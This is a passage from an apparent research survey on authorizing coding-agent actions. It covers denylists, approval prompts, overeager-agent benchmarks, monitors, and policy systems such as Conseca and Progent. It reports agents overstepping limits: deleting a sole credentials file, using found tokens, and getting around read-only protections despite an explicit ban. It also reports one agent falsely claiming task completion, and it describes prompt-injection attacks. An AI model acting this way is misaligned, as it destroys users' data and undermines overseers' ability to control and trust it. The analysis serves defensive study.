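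Users' own rules are much broader. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python:*)`. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, because an interpreter runs whatever script it receives.

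The announcement doesn't specify what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, nearly half had a rule that approves almost anything. If they refer only to users who had made a rule, the proportion is about a quarter. Either is a lot for a mechanism whose main advantage is refusing by default. Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

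An agent that works on a Python project runs Python constantly, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions approves the interpreter. The rule then covers both the tests and any script the agent writes later, including one that deletes an old mirror and follows its links into the live project. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip the reviewing model. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

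### The warning in sudo's manual

System administrators had the same problem long before coding agents existed. On Unix-like systems, the program sudo lets selected users run commands with another account's rights, usually those of the unrestricted root account. Administrators usually give each user an allowlist of commands, but they can also grant ALL commands and then subtract some with an exclamation mark. This second method has the same structure as a coding agent's denylist, which permits every command it does not forbid.

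The manual advises against relying on this. The June 2025 edition, which Arch Linux publishes online, describes subtracting commands from ALL as "generally not effective" and the resulting restrictions as "advisory at best", because a user who may run everything else can reach the forbidden programs indirectly. An older edition on Sudo's website contains the same warning word for word, so the problem has persisted across releases.

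The sudo manual also warns about wildcards in allow rules. Sudo treats a command's arguments as a single string, so a wildcard can match more than one of them. A rule that lets operators read one set of log files can therefore let them read a file that the administrator meant to protect. The manual recommends using a stricter pattern or moving anything complicated from the rules file into a script.

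The older edition of the manual gives two ways to deal with permitted programs that start other programs: avoid granting access to them, or stop them from starting anything. The current edition adds logging and an "intercept" function, which checks each new command against the rules when a program tries to run it. But according to the manual, interception cannot stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files itself.

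The manual mainly covers people who want more access than they have, and most coding agents don't want more. It is a good precedent for the mechanism's limits, but it doesn't show how often a well-meaning agent would run into them.

### What string rules do well

String rules are still worth having because they have several advantages that an instruction in a prompt lacks. They take very little compute, since a program can compare a command with a list of fixed phrases in a single pass over its text. They give the same answer every time, and a developer can read them, test them and share them with colleagues through the project's repository. The harness also enforces them regardless of the model's output.

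Denylists also catch accidents in which the text of the command is itself wrong. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. A rule against deleting the home directory would have stopped it, and would rarely get in the way, because developers almost never want to do that. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 resets, the best candidates for a denylist are commands that would be a mistake nearly every time an agent ran them, such as deleting the home directory or wiping a whole disk.

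Lecture slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for commands as "guardrails against accidents", and Microsoft similarly calls its own terminal approvals a convenience. Even the slides' description is a little generous, because a pattern only guards against accidents that are visible in the command's text.

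## Do written rules and approval prompts fill the gap?

Written rules and approval prompts partly fill the gap left by a string filter. A written rule puts part of the grant g into words the model reads, such as an instruction to leave the live database alone. An approval prompt shows the command to the person who gave the grant. In the clearest test of a written ban, two of three models obeyed it, but the third broke it in 13 of 100 runs. In a test of approval prompts with 1,053 people, 86% approved the dangerous command they saw.

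*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the harness enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as written instructions. Claude Code, for example, adds a project's CLAUDE.md file to the model's input. If that file has an instruction to ask before deleting anything, the model may follow it, but the instruction alone doesn't make the harness check.

### Spelling out what the agent may touch

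Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents overstep on ordinary requests. They call an action overeager when the request doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from one of a preset list of sensitive places.

In one OverEager-Bench scenario, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

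After each run, fixed checks called traps search the logs and files for particular forbidden actions. A single match classifies the run as overeager, even if the agent also finished the task. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs. They confirmed 19 of the 25 that the traps had flagged and found none that the traps had missed.

To test the effect of stating the scope, the researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a block spelling out what the user had consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Sonnet 4.6, the count rose from 3 with the block to 12 without it.

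The effect of writing the scope down nearly disappeared in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied in prompt style, the number of distracting files and other features. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios with no statement of scope and in 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect in the small set as an upper bound for especially sensitive scenarios. Comparing the two results is also uncertain because the small set was unstable. With a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the block was 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

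The harness mattered more than the wording. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of scenarios, depending on the model, while the open-source agent OpenHands did so in 0.2 to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other three, so inaction doesn't explain its low rate.

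Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a harness that asks before it continues, and they attribute the difference to this behavior. However, their appendix shows that they switched off confirmation prompts in all four harnesses, including OpenHands, so the result is not evidence that approval prompts work. Something else in OpenHands, perhaps its built-in instructions or its tools, must have restrained the models.

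### Rules files

Most teams put their rules in a file instead of repeating them in every request. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by adding permission rules to the prompts of two open-source agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under these rules, the agents had to inspect the relevant files first and stay within the task. The study then counted faults of 11 kinds, from unrequested deletions to invalid syntax.

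With the rules, the average fault rate hardly changed, going from 12.77% to 13.02% for the agent smolagents and from 18.19% to 17.04% for OpenHands. The rates of the faults closest to accidental damage did change, but in opposite directions for the two agents. OpenHands made unrequested deletions in 4.5% of runs instead of 7.0%, and needless changes to the computing environment in 17.6% instead of 26.2%, while smolagents did both more often. Both agents also failed at the task more often.

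Do and colleagues had more success when they changed the tools. One of their tools can modify only a single function, so the agent cannot accidentally rewrite the rest of the file with it. When a second model selected the tools and rules relevant to each task, the average fell to 6.11% for smolagents and 12.31% for OpenHands. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and newer ones may follow written rules better.

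In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, independent researcher Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word rules file and gave it to four newer agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, with their permission prompts off. Two of the rules turned out to conflict. One required an idempotency key, a code that stops a system from processing the same payment twice, on any request that a client might retry. The other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified and no more.

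Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the key to places the task hadn't mentioned. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete although it had failed most of those tests. Its reading was defensible because the file also told agents to resolve ambiguity by choosing the strictest reading. A team can't assume that different agents will interpret the same file the same way.

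Dhuri also gave three of the agents chances to take a forbidden action, such as calling a destructive shortcut or obeying a planted instruction. A gate, a simple program with no model in it, blocked and logged forbidden requests. Agents made a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate stopped every one.

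Three against two is too small a difference to show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's script also kept the gate in place for every run in this comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would have got through without the gate. One result does hint that the file helped. Without the file, OpenCode used a broad access token it had found in the repository in all five relevant runs. With a rule against using credentials not supplied for the task, no found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. The PocketOS agent also made the mistake of using a token it had found, so the result deserves a larger test.

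### An explicit ban, tried on three models

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports the clearest test of a written ban. Lim and Neo took 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public collection and cut each one partway through. One model then played the user and simulated the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test played the agent. They tested three models in three situations on each session, for a total of 900 runs.

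The method is meant to keep models from noticing they are in a test. It seems to have worked, because a judging model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and none of the tested models stated outright that it was in an evaluation.

In one situation, the user's credential fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. In another, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. The models changed files anyway in 6 to 31 runs, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so most often. In the last, the agent needs to edit a file that turns out to be read-only, and the models tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 runs.

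A read-only file may have the wrong setting, so an agent that changes it hasn't clearly disobeyed anyone. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those 100 runs for each model with an added rule, presented as part of CLAUDE.md, that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs. In one of them, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

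This effect is much larger than in the other studies, probably because the rule named the exact act that the scenario invited. A general instruction to stay within scope requires the model to judge where the scope ends, and overeager actions happen when it misjudges. A specific ban removes the need for that judgement. It also has an advantage over a denylist entry, because a model can recognize that a differently worded command would have the same forbidden effect.

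But somebody has to think of the ban in advance, and the rule the PocketOS agent quoted didn't cover what the agent did. Even no failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter to a company that runs thousands of sessions a week. A clear instruction can also fail outright, as the Replit freeze did.

### Why the rates run from 0.2% to 94%

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on benign tasks. The study covered the same four harnesses as OverEager-Bench and shared several of its researchers, but OpenHands went from the lowest rate of the four to the highest, averaging 36.16%. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands had a rate of 42.8%, compared with 1.1% in the earlier benchmark.

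Much of the reversal probably comes from SNARE's definition of an overeager run, which is any run where a trap fires or the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked. A forgotten scratch file therefore counts as much as a deleted backup of the credentials. SNARE acknowledges that this rule also catches changes the user would have accepted.

SNARE also tries to elicit overeager behaviour by allocating more runs to the kinds of scenario that have triggered it most often and by adding pressure to the prompts. Some prompts include a claim that a demo is five minutes away. Others include an invitation to "clean up anything else", which arguably permits some of the actions that the study counts as violations. Qu and colleagues call their result an elicitation rate and warn against reading it as the rate in ordinary use.

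The five studies measure quite different things:

| Study | What counts as a violation | How the tasks arose | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, OverEager-Bench | A preset trap for unauthorized changes or sensitive reads | Built to separate careful agents from careless ones | 0.2–27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, SNARE | A trap, or any unrequested file added or deleted | Searched for trouble, with added pressure | 4.8–57.2% |
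| Do and colleagues | Any of 11 faults, including bad syntax and unread files | Routine jobs in real repositories | 3.8–25.1% on average |
| Dhuri | A forbidden request to a mock service | Small projects with a built-in temptation | 5 of 90 gated runs |
| Lim and Neo | One specified act in each situation | Real sessions steered towards a temptation | 1–94% |

The highest figure in Do and colleagues' study, 98.5%, is for agents that read too few or too many files, which can lead to mistakes but isn't itself damage. Rates of unrequested deletion were at most 0.5% when agents wrote code, and 3.5 to 24% when the task was to move or delete files.

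The rate at which an agent oversteps its limits in ordinary use is how often it has a reason to, multiplied by how often it then does. Four of these studies build the reason into most of their tasks, so they estimate only the second number. If a read-only file got in the way in one session out of 500, and the agent bypassed the restriction nine times out of ten, it would do so in 0.18% of sessions. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing the same agent with and without a rule than for predicting how many accidents a company will have.

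### Asking the user

An approval prompt lets the user decide based on what they know they have authorized, including any freeze they have declared, without anyone having to write that knowledge down. This works only if the user reads the prompt and can tell from it what the command will do.

Many users have stopped reading approval prompts or never see them, a pattern security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Zhong and colleagues link 80 of their 290 reports to users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

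The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a user who judges every request correctly will still approve 99% of them. A study would have to include harmful requests to measure whether users notice them.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

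Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's reviewing model, or classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Both allowed the other 110.

People rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers.

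The setting probably exaggerates how careless developers are. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with no data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in it could do real harm. A developer whose customers depend on a database has more reason to check carefully, but may also have a deadline and three other agents running.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells the product and published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Judging the classifier also requires knowing how much harmless work it blocks. But the low human score doesn't depend on that, and it is the more important finding for anyone who relies on prompts.

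Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Researchers outside the company have found similar behaviour. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about accidents may not make them more careful. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but people seldom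 exaggerate how careless they are.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies stopped less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. These results suggest that users' own rules may not make up for their inattention.

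### Fewer prompts, with more in them

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. For a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent issues 300 commands in a session, with any dangerous ones spread evenly, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the harness asks about every command, the user catches 7% of the dangerous ones overall.

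Now suppose the harness asks about only 30 commands, including 60% of the dangerous ones. The user is still fresh and catches 17% of those, or about 10% of the total. Asking a tenth as often stops more harm, as long as the selection includes at least 41% of the dangerous commands. But 10% is still a poor result. Cutting the number of prompts can restore people's initial attention, but that was low in this test.

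The content of the prompt may matter more. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the user approved something that the prompt didn't adequately explain. Prompts usually show the command, so the user sees the same text that a string filter checks. A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` or `prisma migrate diff` can't tell from that text what the command will do. The user knows g, but a prompt that shows only c leaves out s.

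People do reject requests they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete rather than dangerous. Still, a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user sees it before answering many other requests.

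Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permissions. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend prompts that make the consequences clear, show whether the user can reverse them, and separate what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. For the Prisma command, such a prompt might have stated that it would empty 22 tables in the live database and that the user had asked only for changes to some web pages.

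None of these studies tested whether a prompt like that would have raised the 13.6%. Such a prompt seems likely to help, because it supplies the missing fact and gives the user a reason to stop. But the harness would have to determine the command's target and effect before asking, and a harness that can do this could block some commands without asking. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough to get careful attention.

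Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Rejecting the approach would also rule out other commands with the same effect, but the harness would need a way to recognize them.

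## What would an authorization decision have to know?

Authorization means deciding whether an actor may perform an action on a resource at that moment. To decide this well for a coding agent, a harness needs six facts that the text of a command rarely contains: what the command will actually act on and who owns it, what it will change, what the user has permitted, where the credential came from, whether anyone can undo the change, and what the agent has already done in the session. An authorization decision that uses these facts is context-sensitive.

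Harm depends on the command c, the state s and the grant g, but a rule can't take all of s as input because s includes every file on the disk. The six facts are a summary small enough to collect: target (t), effect (e), grant (g), credential (k), recoverability (r) and past actions (p). The harness then computes a decision a(c, t, e, g, k, r, p), which can be something other than "run" or "refuse".

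At least one of these facts was decisive in each of the four well-documented accidents. The decisive fact was the target in the Prisma and directory-link cases, and mainly the grant at Replit. At PocketOS, the target, the credential and recoverability all mattered.

### Where the facts come from

For a file command, the operating system can find the real target by following every link. For a database, the harness can look up the address in the team's inventory, and for a rented disk it can ask the hosting company which environment the disk belongs to. Ownership is harder to establish. Nearly every file on a developer's laptop belongs to the developer's account, so the account name doesn't show that another team depends on a folder. Somebody has to record that dependency, and the record may be out of date. The agent may also change the record by accident if it is in a settings file the agent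 can edit.

A command's effect depends on the current state of the files or data it acts on. Git can report uncommitted edits, and a query can count the rows in a table before a command empties it. The usual mistake is to judge the effect by the command's name, such as the "diff" in `prisma migrate diff`. The state can also change between the check and the action.

Only the user, or an employer through a policy, can supply the grant. A grant is limited in scope and duration, so permission to delete build files for today's task doesn't cover next week's session. A model may read a request too broadly, or mistake an instruction planted in a web page for one from the user. The harness can identify which messages the user typed, so it should take grants from those messages and from policy files the agent can't edit, not from the agent's account of what the user wants.

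The harness can record the credentials it gives the agent at the start and treat any others as ones the agent found. The service that receives a token usually can't make this distinction, which is why Railway accepted the token the PocketOS agent had found. The harness is likely to misclassify tokens that were already in the developer's environment for other jobs, because they appear to have been given to the agent for this one.

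To judge whether a file could be recovered, the harness can check whether it is committed to git and whether a copy exists on another machine. A backup system can report its last successful run, but only a trial restore proves that the copy works. The agent is an unreliable source. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. An undo option may cover only some ways of deleting, as Railway's originally did.

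The harness can look up the agent's past actions in its log of tool calls. The log can show which files the agent created with the harness's own tools and whether its last attempt to change folders succeeded. To find out what a script did while it ran, the harness would also need records from the operating system. The harness should rely on the log rather than the model's own summary of a long session, which may leave things out, and should keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

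### One command in four situations

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix tests that are failing because of stale build files, and the agent proposes `npm run clean`. In this project, the command runs a script that empties the `build` folder and follows any links inside it, deleting the files they lead to. (The standard Linux `rm` deletes only the link, but some clean-up scripts delete the linked files too.) The agent uses the developer's own account throughout, so k stays the same while the other facts vary.

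| What `build` holds | What the harness finds | What the user has permitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable output | The compiler made every file, and rebuilding takes four minutes | Removing stale build files | Run |
| Output and a link to shared files | The link leads to 3,000 images owned by the design team | Removing stale build files, but not the images | Narrow: let the script write only inside the real `build` folder |
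| The only copy of a result | A nine-hour simulation saved its results here, and neither git nor any backup has them | Unclear | Stage: move the folder aside until the user confirms |
| The same result, in a folder the user named | The same as above | "Delete `build`, including last night's results" | Run |

The last two rows have the same files and command, and only the grant differs. In the second row, the operating system would block the script from deleting the images, and the agent could report the error. Staging is fast because renaming a folder on the same disk doesn't copy its contents. It is also better than asking a question when the agent is working overnight and nobody is there to answer.

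It makes sense for the harness to ask when the developer's permission doesn't quite match the files a command would affect. If the developer had named `build` without knowing that it contained a link to another of their own projects, the harness should describe those files and ask about them. Even the developer's clear approval wouldn't be enough for the design team's images, because they belong to someone else, so the harness has to check who owns files as well as where they are.

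*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing policy engines don't suit agents, partly because they return only yes or no. Tallam adds six outcomes: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's rights, modify the arguments, defer until a condition holds, and roll back. The core of the design decides in under ten microseconds, so applying the rules needn't slow an agent down, though collecting the facts will usually take much longer. Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a live agent.

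### Attributes and changing permissions

Researchers in access control worked out much of this before coding agents existed. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, describes systems that decide each request by comparing attributes of the requester and the object with a policy. The policy can also take account of conditions such as the time or the current threat level. In the guide's hospital example, any nurse practitioner in cardiology can view heart patients' records, so a new hire needs no new rule. Similarly, a rule that lets an agent delete its own project's replaceable output would cover build folders that don't exist yet. An allowlist entry for `npm run clean`, however, would allow the command whatever it deleted.

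The guide separates the part of the system that gathers attributes from the parts that make the decision and enforce it. This is useful because a good rule still fails if its facts are wrong. Hu and colleagues require that requesters be unable to change an object's attributes to get the answer they want. A file inside `build` that marks the folder as safe to delete would break this requirement if the agent could create the file. Hu and colleagues also suggest scoring each attribute by the authority behind it, its freshness and how often somebody checks it. A harness could then delete a folder based on this morning's log, but ask first if the only evidence was a label from last year.

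The owner of a file can add people to an access list directly, but an owner who relies on attributes also has to trust everyone who supplies those attributes. The guide warns that the costs may exceed the benefits in the long term, and that some people doing critical work will inevitably run into unexpected refusals. It recommends starting with objects that are well defined and documented. For a software team, that probably means live databases and shared drives before ordinary source files.

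*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) adds time to the decision. In traditional access control, a right exists before anyone uses it and allows repeated access until somebody revokes it. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a right of this kind. In usage control, the system determines whether a right exists when someone tries to use it. The system can check attributes, as in the federal guide. It can also impose obligations, which the requester must fulfil before or during use. Having to copy a folder before deleting it would be an obligation. Finally, it can impose conditions on the state of the whole system, and a code freeze could be one of these.

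Attributes can also change through use, so permission to delete a folder once expires after the deletion, and the system can keep checking while an action is in progress. The script in the September accident deleted about 540 files a second. A monitor that checked every deletion could have stopped it at the first file outside the old mirror, while one that checked once a second might have let several hundred files go. Park and Sandhu leave open how to obtain trustworthy, up-to-date attribute values, which is the hard part for a coding agent.

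### What a monitor can enforce, and where it has to sit

A harness that watches an agent's actions and stops forbidden ones is an execution monitor. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. Treat a run as a sequence of steps σ, and let P(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce the policy only if it meets three requirements:

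- P judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Nothing that happens later can make up for a bad beginning. If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every unacceptable run has already become unacceptable after some finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties, which state that a specified bad thing never happens, such as "The agent never deletes a file it did not create." "The agent eventually restores whatever it deletes" is not a safety property, because the agent could always restore the file later. A rule meant to guarantee recovery should therefore require the agent to copy a file before deleting it.

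Schneider's monitors can record earlier steps. One example prohibits sending messages after reading a file, and needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The same method would have helped the user in Zhong and colleagues' collection who asked an agent to delete only the files it had created. The monitor would keep an initially empty set F and add each new file the agent creates. It would allow the agent to delete a file only if that file is in F, and would then remove the file from F. Overwriting an existing file must not add it to F, or the agent could overwrite the user's work and then be allowed to delete the file.

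This works only if the monitor sees every relevant step and the agent can't alter F. Someone also has to identify all the ways of deleting a file, and Schneider warns that some ways of performing an action may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". But programs on the same machine generally have to send the operating system a request to delete a file, so a monitor can check those requests instead of command names.

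Checking these requests is called system call interposition. *System call interposition* (2025), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a web browser that opened documents in a separate viewer. The viewer let a document read and write other files and start programs. Someone approving the command that opened the viewer would have learned as little about these effects as someone approving `npm test` learns about what the tests will do.

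After several rounds of building such a tool, Garfinkel (2003) wrote in *Traps and Pitfalls* that the technique is powerful but has many problems that can make a tool easy to bypass. One problem is that the path in a request may lead through a link to a file somewhere else. Garfinkel proposed a way of opening files that never follows links, but it breaks programs that need them. Another tool, Systrace, replaces the path in the request with the real one, so that the operating system uses the same path the tool checked. A check like this could have exposed the links in the September accident.

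But the operating system has no access to the user's request. It can detect that a process is about to delete a particular file. The harness has the request, but may have only the name of the script being run. A context-sensitive decision needs both the request and the file operation, so the harness could, for example, turn what the user authorized into limits that the operating system enforces. For a hosted database or a rented disk, the deletion happens on another company's machines, so the check has to happen there or at a gateway that every request passes through.

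### Policies written for one task

A person or a program has to translate a natural-language request into rules. Two systems published in 2025 use a model to write the rules and ordinary code to enforce them.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which writes a new policy for each request. A model receives the request, the agent's tool documentation, and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions planted there can't influence the policy. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. For a file-organizing task, for example, the policy might allow deletions only in the temporary files folder. Ordinary code checks each action against the policy and, if it blocks one, sends the agent the reason.

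Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, with an agent running Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran the tasks five times and averaged the results.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, bans only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, bans every change | 0 |

The agent therefore completed about as many tasks with Conseca as it did under a crude ban on deletion. Conseca's advantage appeared in a separate test, in which an email asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is a good example of using g, but it is a single scenario that the researchers invented.

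Conseca's enforcement code still checks only the text of each action. The policy reflects the grant and whatever information about the state the model had when the task began, but it then works as a string filter tailored to the task. A policy that allowed deletions in `build` would give the same result for the first two rows of the build-folder table, unless the link had been visible in the list of folders. Conseca also checks each action without regard to earlier ones, a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge.

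*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. After a tool returns new information, a model can propose a new policy. A solver (a program that settles logical questions) then checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If it does, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval. A change from "delete in `build`" to "delete in `build/cache`" would go through automatically, but someone would have to approve adding the shared drive.

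Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

In the main tests, though, the system approved all of those expansions automatically to simulate a careless user. The improvement therefore came from the policies the model wrote, not from requiring consent for new rights. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

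These results are weak evidence about accidents. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the rights a task needs, and an agent can do accidental damage with those same rights. For example, an agent asked to clear out a build folder needs the right to delete its contents. The easiest version of Progent to install also can't control an agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent usually include the shell. A second version can, but developers have to add it to the agent's code.

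*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It adds that hostile text in a tool's output could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step in Progent's current version addresses the second objection if the approver reads the proposed expansion properly. Shi and colleagues in turn criticize Conseca for having no comparable check on the policies its model generates. This is a little unfair, because Conseca fixes its policy when the task begins and can't expand it later. However, Conseca therefore can't allow for needs that emerge partway through, such as a request in a manager's email.

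### Must users state everything in advance?

Users can't write a complete policy before a task begins. The developer with the stale build files may not know about the link to the design team's images, and probably wouldn't think to mention it. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that professional rule writers can't foresee every context either, so their rules are too strict in some and too loose in others. Yan's study also suggests this, since the policies users set in advance did worst.

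But context-sensitive authorization doesn't require a complete policy. The user is the main source for only one of the six facts, the grant, and the harness can look up most of the rest. If each fact is either in order or not, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, too many to write a rule for each. Three rules could cover them all: run the command if all six facts are in order, stage it if the only problem is recoverability, and otherwise ask. A team could add rules for narrowing later, as it learned which questions came up most often. In the database reset example, the harness would ask only about the 10 resets aimed at live databases, and it could state in each prompt that the database was live.

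Interpreting the grant remains the weak point. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that every enforcement mechanism assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in writing the policy. None of the surveyed papers on access control dealt with agents that overstep while trying to help. Hu and colleagues warn that policies in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and a hurried request is likely to be more ambiguous still.

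Checking the other facts separately limits the damage if a model misreads the developer's request. If the model wrongly concluded that it covered everything in `build`, the harness would still move the simulation results aside, because it would have found no other copy of them.

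## Can a second model judge each command in context?

A second model can compare a command with what the user asked for, which no string filter can do. In ordinary work, it stops most of the overeager actions it reviews, but it does much worse when the right decision depends on facts it doesn't receive. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's first published test and 81% of unsafe actions in an independent test built around ambiguous requests.

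Auto mode deserves the closest look because Anthropic has published its design and several outside groups have tested it. It also now matters to most Claude Code users because, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless a setting changes that.

### How auto mode decides

The user's deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply first, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. Auto mode then sorts the remaining actions into three tiers:

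- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching code, along with actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. These run immediately.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder, made with the harness's own editing tools. These also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and handing part of the task to another agent. Only these actions go to the classifier.

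One case in Anthropic's incident log began with a request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in git). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, this command would fall into tier 3.

The classifier works in two stages. It first reads the session and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise the classifier rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

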